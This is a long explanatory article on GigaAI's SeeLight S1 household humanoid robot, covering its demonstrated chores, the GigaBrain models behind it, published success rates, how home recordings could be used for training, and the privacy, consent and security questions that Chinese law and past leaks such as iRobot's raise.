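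Wu names only four of the seven subtasks that the S1 can reportedly complete on its own: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning tabletops. "Washing dishes" may mean loading the dishwasher. In July, Fang, Long and colleagues at Science and Technology Daily (房, 龙, 2026) reported in *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* that the S1 had been in the workers' housing since 31 May. They wrote that it could sort and fold clothes there, fetch and put away tableware, tidy the kitchen, put things back in their places on a table, carry objects between rooms and keep people company to some extent. The three subtasks Wu doesn't name may be among these. However, the article doesn't describe a visit to the flats, and its photograph of the tests comes from GigaAI.

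| Chore | Company footage | June demonstration | Skills named in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Folding clothes | Yes | Yes, secondhand report | Yes |
| Washing dishes | Not mentioned | Loaded a dishwasher, secondhand report | Yes |
| Clearing or cleaning a table | Yes | Yes, secondhand report | Yes |
| Chopping and frying | Yes | No | No |
| Making the bed | Yes | No | No |
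| Hanging up laundry | Yes | No | No |
| Cleaning the toilet | Yes | No | No |
| Feeding fish | Yes | No | Still learning |

A family that applied because of the video might expect a robot that cooks and cleans, but get one that warms up leftovers and puts plates in the dishwasher.

### Why the choice of flat matters

The robots could get used to this flat's microwave, counter and bowls during up to a month of on-site training, and GigaAI's research shows how much that can matter. In *GigaBrain-0*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 50 demonstrations to train a robot to clear a table, with the bowls always in the same place. They then tested it five times on each of ten layouts, nine of them new, and it struggled when the bowls had moved. They found similar weaknesses when they gave coloured garments to a robot trained to fold white ones, and when they moved the camera after training from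 a single angle.

The researchers largely fixed these problems by adding artificial training data with more varied scenes, produced with the help of a world model. Success rates rose above 90% for new table layouts and above 80% for new garments and camera angles. So a robot that has practised in one flat won't necessarily fail in another, and GigaAI has presumably also trained the S1's software on recordings from many other rooms.

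But each of those experiments changed one thing at a time. In a new home, the bowls, the lighting, the counter and the microwave all change together. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the paper on GigaAI's newest published controller, reports that the controller had more difficulty when the objects, the scene and the combination of tasks changed at once.

The demonstration also did not show how much engineering each new home would need. Ye Yun told Fang and colleagues that GigaAI relies on its model's general ability to adapt instead of programming the robot for every household. If that works, a family could use the robot soon after delivery. But if each home needed even a week of on-site training, 100 homes would take 100 weeks of work, and GigaAI would need several teams to finish within a few months.

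### From a spoken request to a movement

GigaAI hasn't said which version of its GigaBrain software runs on the S1. The August 2026 paper on GigaBrain-0.7 is probably the best guide. Zhu Zheng, Ye Yun and Shang Dengke, who all work on the S1, co-wrote it, and Ye Yun's description in July of the company's approach to home robots closely matched the paper's design. The paper's tests used other robots, including the Maker H01, which Stuff found very similar in appearance to the S1.

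Ye Yun explains that understanding a request is easier for a robot than carrying it out. A robot can readily interpret "hand me that glass of water", but it also has to handle steps not included in the instruction. It must locate the glass, grip it firmly enough, move it smoothly if it is full, and let go only when the other person is holding it.

GigaBrain-0.7 divides the work among three AI models. They take instructions as text, so the S1 presumably uses other software to transcribe speech first. The model GigaAI calls System 2 then describes the scene in the camera image and writes the next subtask. In the researchers' example, it turns an instruction to hang an item on a hanger into "pick up the red hat". For the chicken wings, the first subtask might be to open the fridge.

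System 3, a world model, generates a short video of how the scene should change during the subtask. The last frame becomes a picture of the goal, for example an open fridge door.

System 1 produces the movement. It takes the camera images, a short memory of earlier ones, the positions of the robot's joints, the subtask and the goal picture, and generates an "action chunk", a brief sequence of commands for the robot's arms, grippers and other moving parts. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats until the task is finished.

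The memory helps because different stages of a task can look alike. A closed microwave, for example, looks much the same before and after heating food. In one of the researchers' tests, a robot without memory got stuck repeating the same movement, while one with memory went on to the next stage.

System 1 generates its action chunks by a method known as flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

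*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

As *τ* goes from 0 to 1, *x* changes from pure noise to the recorded movement. The model learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the model starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps until it has a usable movement. This suits housework because there are many good ways to reach for a plate, and a model that averaged the recorded examples could aim between two good paths and hit something.

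The original GigaBrain-0, from October 2025, did all this with a single model and no goal picture. It took in colour images and depth, the distance to each point in view. It used these to write the next subgoal in words, plot the gripper's path as ten points on the image and then produce an action chunk. To teach it subgoals, Ye and colleagues cut recorded demonstrations into pieces wherever the gripper opened or closed, since that usually marks the end of a step. Another AI model labelled each piece with a stock phrase, such as "pick" or "open" followed by the name of the object.

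GigaAI first trains each version on a large, mixed collection of recordings, which for GigaBrain-0.7 totals about 37,000 hours and covers 16 types of robot. It then fine-tunes the model on people's demonstrations of one task. GigaBrain-0 needed 100 demonstrations for clearing a table, 300 for folding laundry and 489 for making a drink from powder and water.

GigaBrain-0.7's three models have about 11.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in total, which is a lot for a computer inside a robot. GigaAI hasn't said whether the S1 does its computing on board. The robot could run a smaller model. A cut-down GigaBrain-0 with 402 million parameters took only 0.13 seconds per prediction on a compact computer designed for robots, and it successfully cleared tables 80% of the time.

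### How often it succeeds

The success rates in GigaAI's papers have risen quickly. In its first paper, GigaBrain-0 beat π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on all six tasks, by 30 percentage points for folding laundry and 10 for moving boxes. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that GigaBrain-0's successor made the drink every time, up from 90%, and succeeded more than 80% of the time at folding and collecting laundry.

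The scores were lower on RoboChallenge, a public test in which developers' models remotely control physical robots through 30 set tasks. An intermediate version, GigaBrain-0.1, led the ranking in February 2026 with a success rate of 51.67%, against 42.67% for Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.5. Some of those tasks may be harder than GigaAI's own, but GigaAI could also choose tests that suit its robot.

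The most relevant figures for the S1 come from the tests of GigaBrain-0.7 on the Maker H01. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned each model on demonstrations of the task before testing it:

| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | GigaBrain-0.1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish clean-up and washing | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Storing household items | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| Food preparation and heating | 85% | 40% | 50% |
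| Kneading play-dough | 79% | 42% | 50% |
| Arranging tableware | 76% | 46% | 51% |
| Sweeping up rice | 46% | 25% | 25% |
| Sorting cubes | 42% | 21% | 8% |
| Average | 74% | 43% | 45% |

If these results carry over to the S1, the new software is much better at the chores that GigaAI has demonstrated. The S1's performance in June is harder to explain if it was still running an older version, since GigaBrain-0.1 managed to prepare and heat food only 40% of the time. Perhaps the S1 already had better software, or the training in the flat was more thorough than in these tests. Wu may also have seen one of the robot's better attempts.

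The perfect score for dishes may overstate the robot's reliability, because the researchers typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per task. A robot that fails 10% of the time would still get through 20 trials without a failure about once in eight. Results also vary within the paper. The full version of GigaBrain-0.7 sorted cubes successfully 42% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another.

The robot can also fail at simple requests. On the H01, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84% over six tasks that tested whether it followed instructions, such as taking the fork on the left of the plate. But it succeeded only 56% of the time when it had to pick up a spoon of a particular colour.

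The weakest results came when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning. In familiar conditions, the H01 averaged 58% over three complex tasks: folding jumbled clothes, tidying a couch and disposing of rubbish. In unfamiliar conditions, it averaged 13% over folding, sorting items and microwave heating. The two sets of tasks differ, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. The individual scores in unfamiliar conditions were 30%, 10% and 0%, so the robot succeeded at microwave heating in at most 30% of attempts. These scores are a better guide to how the S1 would perform on its first day in a new home than the breakfast in Wuhan, unless GigaAI trains it there first.

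### Why long chores go wrong

Household chores consist of many steps, and one failure can spoil the whole job. Heating food takes more than ten, according to Wu. If a chore has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The table shows the result for a chore with 12 steps, and for five such chores in a row:

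| Reliability of each step | One chore | All five chores |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 89% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

If making breakfast took 12 steps, a robot that got 19 out of 20 steps right would fail to make breakfast nearly half the time. The H01's 85% success rate at preparing and heating food would imply that each step worked about 98.7% of the time, if that task also took 12 steps. That is good by the standards of robotics, but a family that wanted a hot breakfast every day would have about one failure a week.

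The robot can do much better if it notices a failed step and tries again. Suppose that it notices a failure with probability *d*, and that a second attempt works with probability *r*. The chance of getting through the step, with one retry allowed, becomes:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

If the robot detects every failure and retries once, and each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time. The 12-step chore then succeeds 97% of the time, up from 54% without retries. For a chore of this length, adding the retry helps more than raising every step's reliability to 99% without retries.

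The figure drops to 73% if the robot notices only half of its failures, and to about the same level if it notices every failure but its second attempt works only half the time. Repeated failure is a realistic worry because the cause often persists. A robot that has misjudged the position of a door handle may well misjudge it again. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass or pouring milk beside the cup, can't be fixed by trying again.

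GigaBrain-0.7 can recover from some mistakes. Besides producing the goal picture, System 3 estimates how far a task has progressed. In one example, the estimate fell sharply when a box lid dropped and rose again as the robot recovered the lid. During training, these estimates are used to label movements as helpful or unhelpful. When the robot is working, the software directs System 1 to produce the helpful kind, without comparing several possible movements first. The model has therefore learnt to retry when the camera images show a need for it. The paper doesn't report how often the model detects a mistake.

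The goal pictures and progress estimates seem to help. With both, a pair of robot arms succeeded at wrapping gifts 80% of the time, up from zero. The arms could already fold clothes every time, but their average time fell from 107 seconds to 75. These were fixed laboratory arms with fine-tuned software, so the S1 may be much slower in a home.

Ye Yun told China Daily that the S1 keeps working until a task is finished, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. Nobody has published how often the robot succeeds at this.

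### Is a person controlling it?

GigaAI presents the S1 as autonomous. None of the reports describes anyone steering it during the June demonstration, but they also don't mention any check for remote control. Wu writes that the robot completes its subtasks independently but doesn't explain how this was established. Zhu Zheng's statement that the robot isn't following a script rules out a fixed routine, but not a person operating it with hand controllers.

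eWeek contrasts China's push for fully autonomous robots with Gatsby, a start-up in San Francisco whose service lets remote workers take over for difficult tasks. The comparison is about the two countries' industries in general. It doesn't include a promise from GigaAI that nobody will operate the S1 remotely in people's homes.

Wang and colleagues explain that during training, GigaAI's robots first work alone, and an expert takes over when they run into trouble. Software then smooths the transition from robot to expert so that the model can learn from the whole recording. GigaBrain-0.7 learns from similar corrections, which helped raise the H01's success rate at installing a bearing, a factory task, from 20% to 100%. GigaAI could use the same method to help robots in the family trial, perhaps remotely, but it has announced no such plan.

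The company could settle the matter by stating, for each video and demonstration, whether an operator was connected and how many times a person intervened. A visiting reporter could also disconnect the flat's internet and any mobile link. If the robot kept working, nobody outside the building would be controlling it. A stop would prove little, because the S1 might rely on remote computers even without an operator.

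## What data does the robot gather, and what is it for?

Hubei Giga World Robot Co says that, with users' informed consent, it will collect the data that the SeeLight S1 generates while performing tasks. Ye Yun told China Daily that the firm would use the data only for product research and optimisation, including verifying the robot's functions, identifying faults and developing upgrades. The firm hasn't published a list of what the robot records. GigaAI's papers show that recordings like these can also train the general AI models behind all its robots, including those in factories.

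Read narrowly, "while performing tasks" means the S1 records nothing when it is idle. But it has to listen for spoken commands before it has a task, and it scans a new home before it does any chores. The statement doesn't make clear whether the firm would keep data from either.

### What a recording contains

The GigaBrain-0.7 paper, by Ye and colleagues, describes a standard format for training recordings. Each recording has a written instruction, camera images, joint positions, the position and opening of the grippers, and the speed of the base. The paper's real-robot data contains about 28 sets of images and measurements per second, and the average recording lasts 41 seconds.

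None of these details is specific to the S1, whose sensors GigaAI hasn't listed:

| Type of data | What it adds | What is known about the S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Objects, rooms and anyone in view | GigaAI's models need them, but the number of cameras is unpublished |
| Depth maps | Distance to each point in view | It maps rooms in 3D, but the sensor is unknown |
| Speech | The request | It obeys spoken commands, but may keep only the text |
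| Joint, gripper and base positions | The robot's movements | It needs them to move, but storage is unconfirmed |
| Forces | How hard it grips or pushes | No information |
| Failures | Mistakes to avoid | The aim of finding faults implies that it records them |
| Human corrections | Ways to recover from mistakes | No information about homes |

Ye and colleagues do not list force among the recorded fields. If the S1 records the same fields, a recording of a dropped glass would show the gripper's opening and the glass falling, but not how hard the gripper was squeezing. Engineers might be able to estimate the force from the motors, but without touch data, the recordings would be less useful for delicate jobs.

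GigaAI's staff would probably watch some of the footage. The company uses AI models to tidy up the written instructions and divide videos into subtasks, but people check samples and correct unclear cases. When a recording causes unusually large errors during training, researchers go back to the original video to find out why. The paper describes GigaAI's training data in general, and the company may handle home recordings differently. If it doesn't, families should know before they consent that staff may watch videos of their homes.

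### The data pyramid

GigaAI ranks its training data in a five-layer "data pyramid", which it described in a funding announcement reproduced in AI云资讯's *极佳视界再获10亿B2轮融资持续领跑世界模型驱动的物理AGI* (2026). The bottom layer is internet video, which is plentiful but doesn't include the joint movements a robot would need to copy an action. Real-robot data, at the top, is scarcer but includes these movements.

The GigaBrain-0.7 paper shows how much of each kind GigaAI used for its newest published controller:

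| Layer, from the top | Example | Hours used |
|---|---|---|
| Real-robot data | A robot loads a dishwasher | 20,536 (55%) |
| Simulation | A virtual robot moves virtual objects | 1,454 (4%) |
| World-model output | A real recording with a new table or lighting | 4,153 (11%) |
| Human recordings | A person picks up cups with a handheld gripper | 11,114 (30%) |
| Internet video | Someone cooks on camera | Not part of this total |

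Real-robot data is now the largest category here, even though it is at the tip of the pyramid. In February, Wang and colleagues reported training GigaBrain-0.5 on more than 6,000 hours of world-model output and about 4,000 hours of real-robot data. By August, GigaAI was using five times as much real-robot data and about a third less world-model output. This greater reliance on real-robot data makes 100 robots working in homes more valuable to the company.

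The June announcement lists the S1 first among the hardware and software that supports the pyramid. The other hardware is a low-cost robot, a handheld device and a first-person recording kit, all designed for data collection. GigaAI therefore seems to have expected the S1 to supply training data as well as do housework. But the S1 isn't among the 16 types of robot in the GigaBrain-0.7 data. Perhaps no recordings from the workers' housing had reached the model by August, or perhaps the researchers counted the S1 as a Maker H01, which it closely resembles.

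GigaAI already had some data from home-like settings. *GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of hours of robot data collected in settings that included private residences and apartment interiors, totalling 3,100 square metres. The innovation centre's training ground, which contains mock-ups of homes, is exactly that size. If it is the same place, the "private residences" were probably sets. A set can have a real fridge and sofa, but it is unlikely to have a drawer that sticks or a cupboard that someone has overfilled for years. Lived-in homes would provide many such problems.

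### How much could 100 homes add?

GigaAI expects to have accumulated one million hours of training data by the end of 2026, including data collected without a robot, such as by people using handheld grippers. The target is still ambitious, since GigaBrain-0.7 used 37,257 hours, less than 4% of that amount. The company may have many more recordings that it hadn't yet cleaned or used.

The family trial could contribute only a small share of the target, even if every robot recorded for the S1's full eight-hour battery life each day:

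| Assumptions, over 90 days | Hours | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robots, 8 hours a day | 72,000 | 7.2% |
| 100 robots, 1 hour a day | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 20 robots, 1 hour a day | 1,800 | 0.18% |

The first row is a maximum. It would more than triple GigaBrain-0.7's real-robot data, but few families have eight hours of suitable chores a day, and GigaAI removes long periods of inactivity before training. An hour a day is more realistic for a robot that makes breakfast in eight minutes. The third row would apply if the company moved 20 robots through 100 homes. There was no sign by early December that the trial had started, so it will add little or nothing to the total for 2026.

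GigaAI also has easier ways to collect hours of data. The innovation centre's 24,000 records a day would total about 270 hours if they were as long as the average record in GigaBrain-0.7's data. A hundred homes that each produced an hour of data a day would add up to 100 hours, and the company would have to support robots all over Wuhan to get them.

Ye and colleagues found that models trained on more robot data were better at handling fruit and folding jumbled clothes. The amount of data mattered more for folding, probably because cloth can end up in so many shapes. In a separate test, the team started with 3,000 hours of robot data and added recordings of people using handheld grippers, first-person recordings, or both. Each addition improved performance, and both together worked best. But each also increased the total amount of data, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement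 came from variety.

Variety is probably the better reason to go into homes, since GigaBrain-0.7 performs worse when several things are unfamiliar at once. The model is likely to learn more from a robot's first morning in a new kitchen than from its ninetieth in the same one. If GigaAI mainly wants variety, it would do better to move robots between homes every few weeks than to leave each with one family for months. Longer stays would be more useful for capturing rare events, such as a visit from a toddler or a broken fridge handle.

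Failures may be even more valuable. If 100 families each asked for one hot breakfast a day for 90 days, the robots would make 9,000 attempts. At the H01's 85% success rate for preparing and heating food, 1,350 of them would fail. At eight minutes each, the failures would take up 180 hours, or less than 0.02% of the million-hour target. But GigaAI would learn from them what goes wrong in up to 100 different kitchens, which it might not learn from another few thousand hours on a training ground.

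### Turning one recording into many

GigaWorld-0, from November 2025, is a set of AI models that turn a limited number of recordings into more varied training material. One model changes the look of a scene while keeping the shapes and movements the same. For example, it can turn a video of a robot picking up a bowl from a white table into one with a wooden table or dimmer light. GigaAI can then teach the robot that the colour of the table is irrelevant, without filming the task again.

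Another model changes the viewpoint. This is harder, because moving the robot also changes the movements it needs to make. The bowl stays where it is, so the gripper still has to reach the same point in the room. Let *A* be the original position and orientation of the robot's base, *B* the new one and *T* the gripper's recorded position relative to the base. The gripper's new relative position, *K*, must satisfy:

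*BK* = *AT*, so *K* = *B*⁻¹*AT*

For example, if the base moves 10 centimetres to the left, the gripper has to reach 10 centimetres further to the right. The software recalculates this reach throughout the movement and generates a matching video.

A third model replaces a person's hands with robot arms in first-person video. It hides the hands, calculates how a robot's joints would have to move to follow the same path, and fills in the arms. This could make recordings of people doing housework useful for training robots, although a person can make some movements that a robot can't.

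GigaWorld-0 can also generate a new video from a single picture and an instruction, such as "put the yellow bowl into the sink". A separate model then estimates the joint movements from the video. Here both the scene and the action are artificial, so a mistake in either could teach the robot something false. GigaAI scores the videos for consistent geometry, physical plausibility and fit with the instruction, and rejects the worst.

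Benchmark results for the videos' realism are mixed. GigaWorld-0's video model scored 82.07 on the robot part of PBench, a test of video quality, ahead of the next-best model's 79.95. On DreamGen Bench, it matched the best models on one measure of following instructions, but its scores for physical realism were the lowest of five models in two of the three categories and second-lowest in the other. This is a significant weakness in robot training data, because a convincing video of a cup passing through a table edge could do more harm than a physically accurate video that looks worse.

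The artificial data helped GigaBrain-0 cope with unfamiliar scenes, but the GigaWorld-0 paper's abstract goes too far in attributing strong performance on physical robots to training without "any real-world interaction". GigaBrain-0 also learned from real recordings of people's demonstrations, which the artificial data supplemented.

GigaAI could also train robots in a virtual copy of a family's home, long after the S1 had left. GigaWorld-0 includes software that reconstructs a room in 3D from a few images, adds objects with estimated weight and friction, and works out how a robot could move them. GigaAI hasn't announced a plan to do this, but such a copy could count as product research under the firm's statement.

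### Learning from attempts and corrections

A recording of an attempt is most useful if the software can identify which parts went well. GigaBrain-0.5M*, from February 2026, does this with a world model that predicts both the scene and the robot's progress, as GigaBrain-0.7's does. GigaAI trained the GigaBrain-0.5M* world model on about 4,000 hours of real-robot data.

During training, each step before the end costs the robot one point, success costs nothing and failure brings a large penalty. The predicted value *v* of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, as long as the robot is likely to succeed. To judge a movement lasting *n* steps, the software calculates its "advantage". Leaving out a factor that gives later steps less weight, this is:

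advantage = −*n* + *v*(after) − *v*(before)

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the model predicts that it needs 100 more steps. Ten steps later, the model predicts only 80 more. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is progressing faster than predicted. If a sleeve had slipped and the model still predicted 100 more steps, the advantage would be −10. The software marks each movement as helpful or unhelpful by comparing its advantage with a threshold.

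Predicting future images makes these judgements more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested the model on about a million images from eight tasks and compared its ranking of situations with the correct ranking. The model scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, when it predicted both progress and future images, but 0.73 when it predicted progress alone. A different kind of AI model, which did not predict future images, also scored 0.80, though it was slower and its estimates were slightly less accurate.

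GigaAI trains the robot with these predictions, records the robot's attempts and the experts' corrections, retrains both the world model and the controller on the results, and then repeats the cycle. The robot's success rate at packing boxes and making espresso was about 30 percentage points higher than with a version of RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for learning from attempts. GigaAI built that version on its own controller and left out the predicted scenes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the predictions help, but it doesn't show that GigaAI's robots are better than Physical Intelligence's.

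The GigaBrain-0.7 paper gives a clearer idea of what corrections add. The researchers measured success rates on four tasks at successive stages of training:

| Task | After demonstrations | After training on stored attempts | After further attempts with live corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a link | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Packing a gift box | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Fastening a cable tie | 0% | 40% | 100% |
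| Installing a bearing | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Average | 30% | 57.5% | 100% |

The stored attempts included failures and some corrections. Training on them nearly doubled the average, but the larger improvement came when the researchers put the retrained robot back to work and corrected it where it still struggled. The paper doesn't report how many corrections this took, so the expert time required for each improvement is unknown.

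None of these tasks is ordinary housework, and the researchers could repeat them under controlled conditions. But if the results apply to homes, GigaAI would get only part of the benefit from recordings studied later. To get the rest, it would need someone to help the robot when it got stuck. A family member could do this by guiding the arm or moving a bowl, but GigaAI's method uses trained operators.

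### Does the robot learn in the home?

Ye Yun has said that the S1 "keeps learning through daily use". The robot can update its map of the home on the spot, but its skills, such as gripping a cup, probably improve through periodic updates that GigaAI trains on its own computers.

The published training methods suggest that the robots' data will be used for retraining in a data centre. After its main training, GigaBrain-0.5 went through 20,000 rounds of further training for each task, with 256 examples in each round, which would be hard to do on a household robot. Wang and colleagues also describe learning from attempts as a cycle of collecting data and retraining. Ye Yun's statement that the data will "drive iterative upgrades" fits this cycle better than constant learning on the robot.

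The S1 could do some learning in the home. GigaBrain-0.7's last training stage uses a smaller learning system to update the controller between batches of attempts, and GigaAI might eventually run something similar there. In the published tests, however, a human operator was present to correct the robot. GigaBrain-0.7's short-term memory doesn't count as learning, since it gives the robot no new skill.

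The distinction matters for privacy because periodic retraining generally requires the company to upload the robot's recordings, while a robot that learned entirely by itself could keep them at home. With periodic updates, a robot that dropped a bowl on Monday might make the same mistake every day until the next update, but that update could also include what robots learned in the 99 other homes.

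### Could home data train factory robots?

Most families would probably take "product research and optimisation" to mean making the S1 better at housework. GigaAI could reasonably read it more broadly, because its home and factory robots use the same family of models. GigaBrain-0.7 uses largely the same parameters to control different robots, with small separate components for each robot's joints and movements. If GigaAI trained the model on a recording of an S1 closing a cupboard, the training would change parameters that also help a factory robot install a bearing.

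GigaAI's own plans support the broader reading. In its June announcement, the company says that real data from its home and factory businesses will feed back into the data pyramid. It also sells its models to robot makers and industrial customers through software, licences and online access. In an August text on Jinri Redian (今日热点网), GigaAI says that experience from the furniture malls where it plans to test robots will help its world model understand homes. None of these texts specifically mentions recordings from the family trial. GigaAI could keep those recordings separate, but it would then lose much of their value for its general models.

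The data could also influence models outside GigaAI's control. Ye and colleagues promise to release GigaBrain-0.7's pretrained parameters to the public. If the company did the same with a later version trained on home recordings, other firms could build on that model without receiving the videos. Few volunteers would guess from "product research" that recordings of their housework might help improve other companies' robots.

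Training shared models isn't necessarily a misuse of the data, since families would benefit if a controller that learns from many settings also works better in homes, as it may. But the firm's statement doesn't let families distinguish between using their data to find a fault in their own robot and using it to train a model that GigaAI sells to factories. Even if privacy law allows one consent form to cover both uses, the firm could ask about each separately. A family that agreed only to fault-finding could still receive updates trained on data from other homes.

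## What protects the people in the home?

China's privacy law gives strong rights to anyone a home robot films, including visitors who never agreed to the trial. The rules on physical safety are weaker. Existing standards for robots like the SeeLight S1 are mostly voluntary, and the government did not propose mandatory safety standards for humanoids until December 2026. A family whose child was hurt would probably have a good claim for compensation, but GigaAI has not announced any insurance or published a safety test.

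### What the firm must ask

The main privacy law is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). It holds the "personal information handler" responsible, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). In the family trial, that could be the Wuhan firm, GigaAI or both. If they decide together, they share liability for any harm. If GigaAI is a separate handler and the Wuhan firm passes it recordings, the Wuhan firm must name GigaAI to the family and get separate consent.

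Consent has to be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. A data handler must tell people what it will collect and why, how long it will keep the data and how they can exercise their rights before it collects anything. The firm promised informed consent in its June statement to China Daily but gave no retention period, so the trial contract would have to add one.

Article 6 requires a clear and reasonable purpose and limits collection to the minimum needed for it. A purpose as broad as "product research and optimisation" may not be clear enough. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily (法治日报) in July that companies should disclose model training separately and prominently rather than rely on a general clause. If the firm first got consent to use the data only to look for faults and later wanted to train factory robots with it, it would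 need new consent because the purpose would have changed.

A family can also withdraw its consent, and the firm must make this easy. The firm must then delete the data, though the withdrawal doesn't make its earlier use of the data unlawful. Under Article 16, the firm can't refuse a service because someone withholds consent, unless it needs the data to provide the service.

That exception could cause a dispute in the trial. The S1 can't find a plate without its cameras, so a family that refused all filming would have to give the robot back. But the robot could heat food without the company keeping the video. The company might reply that it is offering a research trial that needs the recordings. Its case would be stronger if the contract described the loan as research from the start than if it simply offered a free household robot.

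### A grandchild comes to visit

Suppose a couple in their seventies have an S1 and have signed the consent form. When their six-year-old granddaughter comes for lunch, the robot films her while it clears the table, even though her parents haven't signed anything.

The grandparents are probably not liable under PIPL, which exempts people who handle personal information for family affairs. The firm has no such exemption. Because the girl is under 14, all her personal information counts as sensitive. The firm can handle it only if it has a specific purpose, a real need for the data, strict protection and the consent of a parent or other guardian. It must also have special rules for children's data and assess the privacy risks beforehand.

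The grandparents' signature doesn't normally count as a guardian's. Under China's Civil Code, parents are a child's guardians, and grandparents take over only if the parents have died or are unable to act as guardians. The other legal grounds don't help the firm much either. The girl isn't a party to the loan contract, and the exception for protecting life and health applies to emergencies, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary lunch. PIPL also lacks the general "legitimate interests" ground that companies often use in Europe. So if the firm kept recognisable footage of her, it would very probably break the law.

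It is less clear whether the firm needs consent if the robot uses live images only to avoid bumping into a child and deletes them immediately. The law treats even brief collection and use as handling, so on a strict reading the firm would still need it. But a robot that couldn't look at children would be far more dangerous to them. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, points out that PIPL still lacks practical guidance for devices that are always present and sensing.

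Blurring the girl's face might not be enough to anonymise the recording. PIPL excludes anonymised information only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original, and someone could still identify her from her voice, her grandparents or their living room.

If her parents found out, they could ask for a copy of the footage, demand its deletion, complain to the authorities or sue. To claim compensation, they would have to show harm, but the firm would then have to prove it was not at fault. In serious cases, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue.

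A company could easily delete the video, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it would be hard. Where deletion is technically hard, PIPL lets a company keep the data as long as it only stores and protects it. The law doesn't specify whether the company must also withdraw a model trained on that data.

The firm could avoid most of this by adding a guest mode that stops all recording, or by asking regular visitors for consent in advance. Zhang recommends that home robots process data locally where possible, show clearly when a camera or microphone is on, and make both easy to turn off. Chen Yingying of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation told Fang and colleagues that a robot with an on-board "brain" could keep data inside the home. Keeping data there would protect families well, but GigaAI would lose the recordings it needs for retraining.

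### If the robot becomes a companion

China has also had rules for human-like AI since 15 July 2026. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. A robot that only heats food and responds to commands would fall outside them.

The S1 may not stay outside the rules for companionship services for long, since GigaAI also wants it to keep people company. If the robot offered lasting companionship, its provider would need a guardian's consent for users under 14 and couldn't present it to any minor as a virtual relative. The provider would have to remind people to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. It would need separate consent to train models on sensitive data from the conversations. It would also have to assess the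 service's safety at launch and report to the provincial internet regulator.

The project may also need an ethics review. Rules issued in spring 2026 require outside experts to review certain AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. 段 and colleagues think companion robots could fall under another category, systems that strongly affect people's emotions. GigaAI hasn't said whether the S1 has had such a review.

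### The pictures from the test Roombas

Consent offers little protection if the recordings later leak. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* on 15 leaked screenshots from test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by the American company iRobot. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor. The robots had taken the pictures in 2020 in the homes of employees and paid testers.

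iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label pictures so that software can learn to recognise objects. Some of the labellers, gig workers in Venezuela, then posted images in private groups on social media. iRobot had shared more than two million images with Scale AI, so the 15 were a tiny fraction.

iRobot replied that these were development robots, with hardware and software that its retail models didn't have. It said the testers had agreed in writing to send it data, including video, and that the robots carried bright green stickers warning of recording. The company had left it to the testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way. It called the leak a breach of its agreements and said it was ending its relationship with the provider responsible.

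iRobot had consent forms, stickers and confidentiality agreements, but the pictures still leaked because remote workers could see recognisable people and copy the images. Several testers later told Guo they hadn't understood that people would look at the footage.

GigaAI's published methods also have people check samples of its training data. PIPL would require the company to supervise any labelling contractor, and the contractor couldn't subcontract the work without permission. If images leaked, the company would have to tell regulators and usually the families. But these duties wouldn't help retrieve a picture once someone had posted it. It would be safer to blur people before any worker sees the footage and not to record in bathrooms, although the promotional video shows the S1 cleaning one.

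### Could someone break into it?

Research on Unitree, a large Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, shows that an outsider could access a robot's cameras and motors too. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth system that owners use to connect several Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, to Wi-Fi. Someone nearby could use the flaw to take full control of a robot. Because the robots shared the same built-in keys, an infected one could also attack others within range.

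Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics found separately that a G1 regularly sent data about its condition to outside servers without notifying its owner. At the end of September, Unitree publicly acknowledged the security problems, said it had finished most of the fixes and promised to send them out as updates. Makris and Finisterre had complained that the company stopped answering them before they went public with their findings.

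The S1 comes from a different company and may not have the same flaws, but nobody appears to have published a security test of it. GigaAI's robots would presumably share software, and the first 100 are apparently in one housing complex, so an attack exploiting a flaw like Unitree's could spread quickly there. An intruder who took over an S1 could spy on a family, as with a robot vacuum, and could also open doors or turn on a hob.

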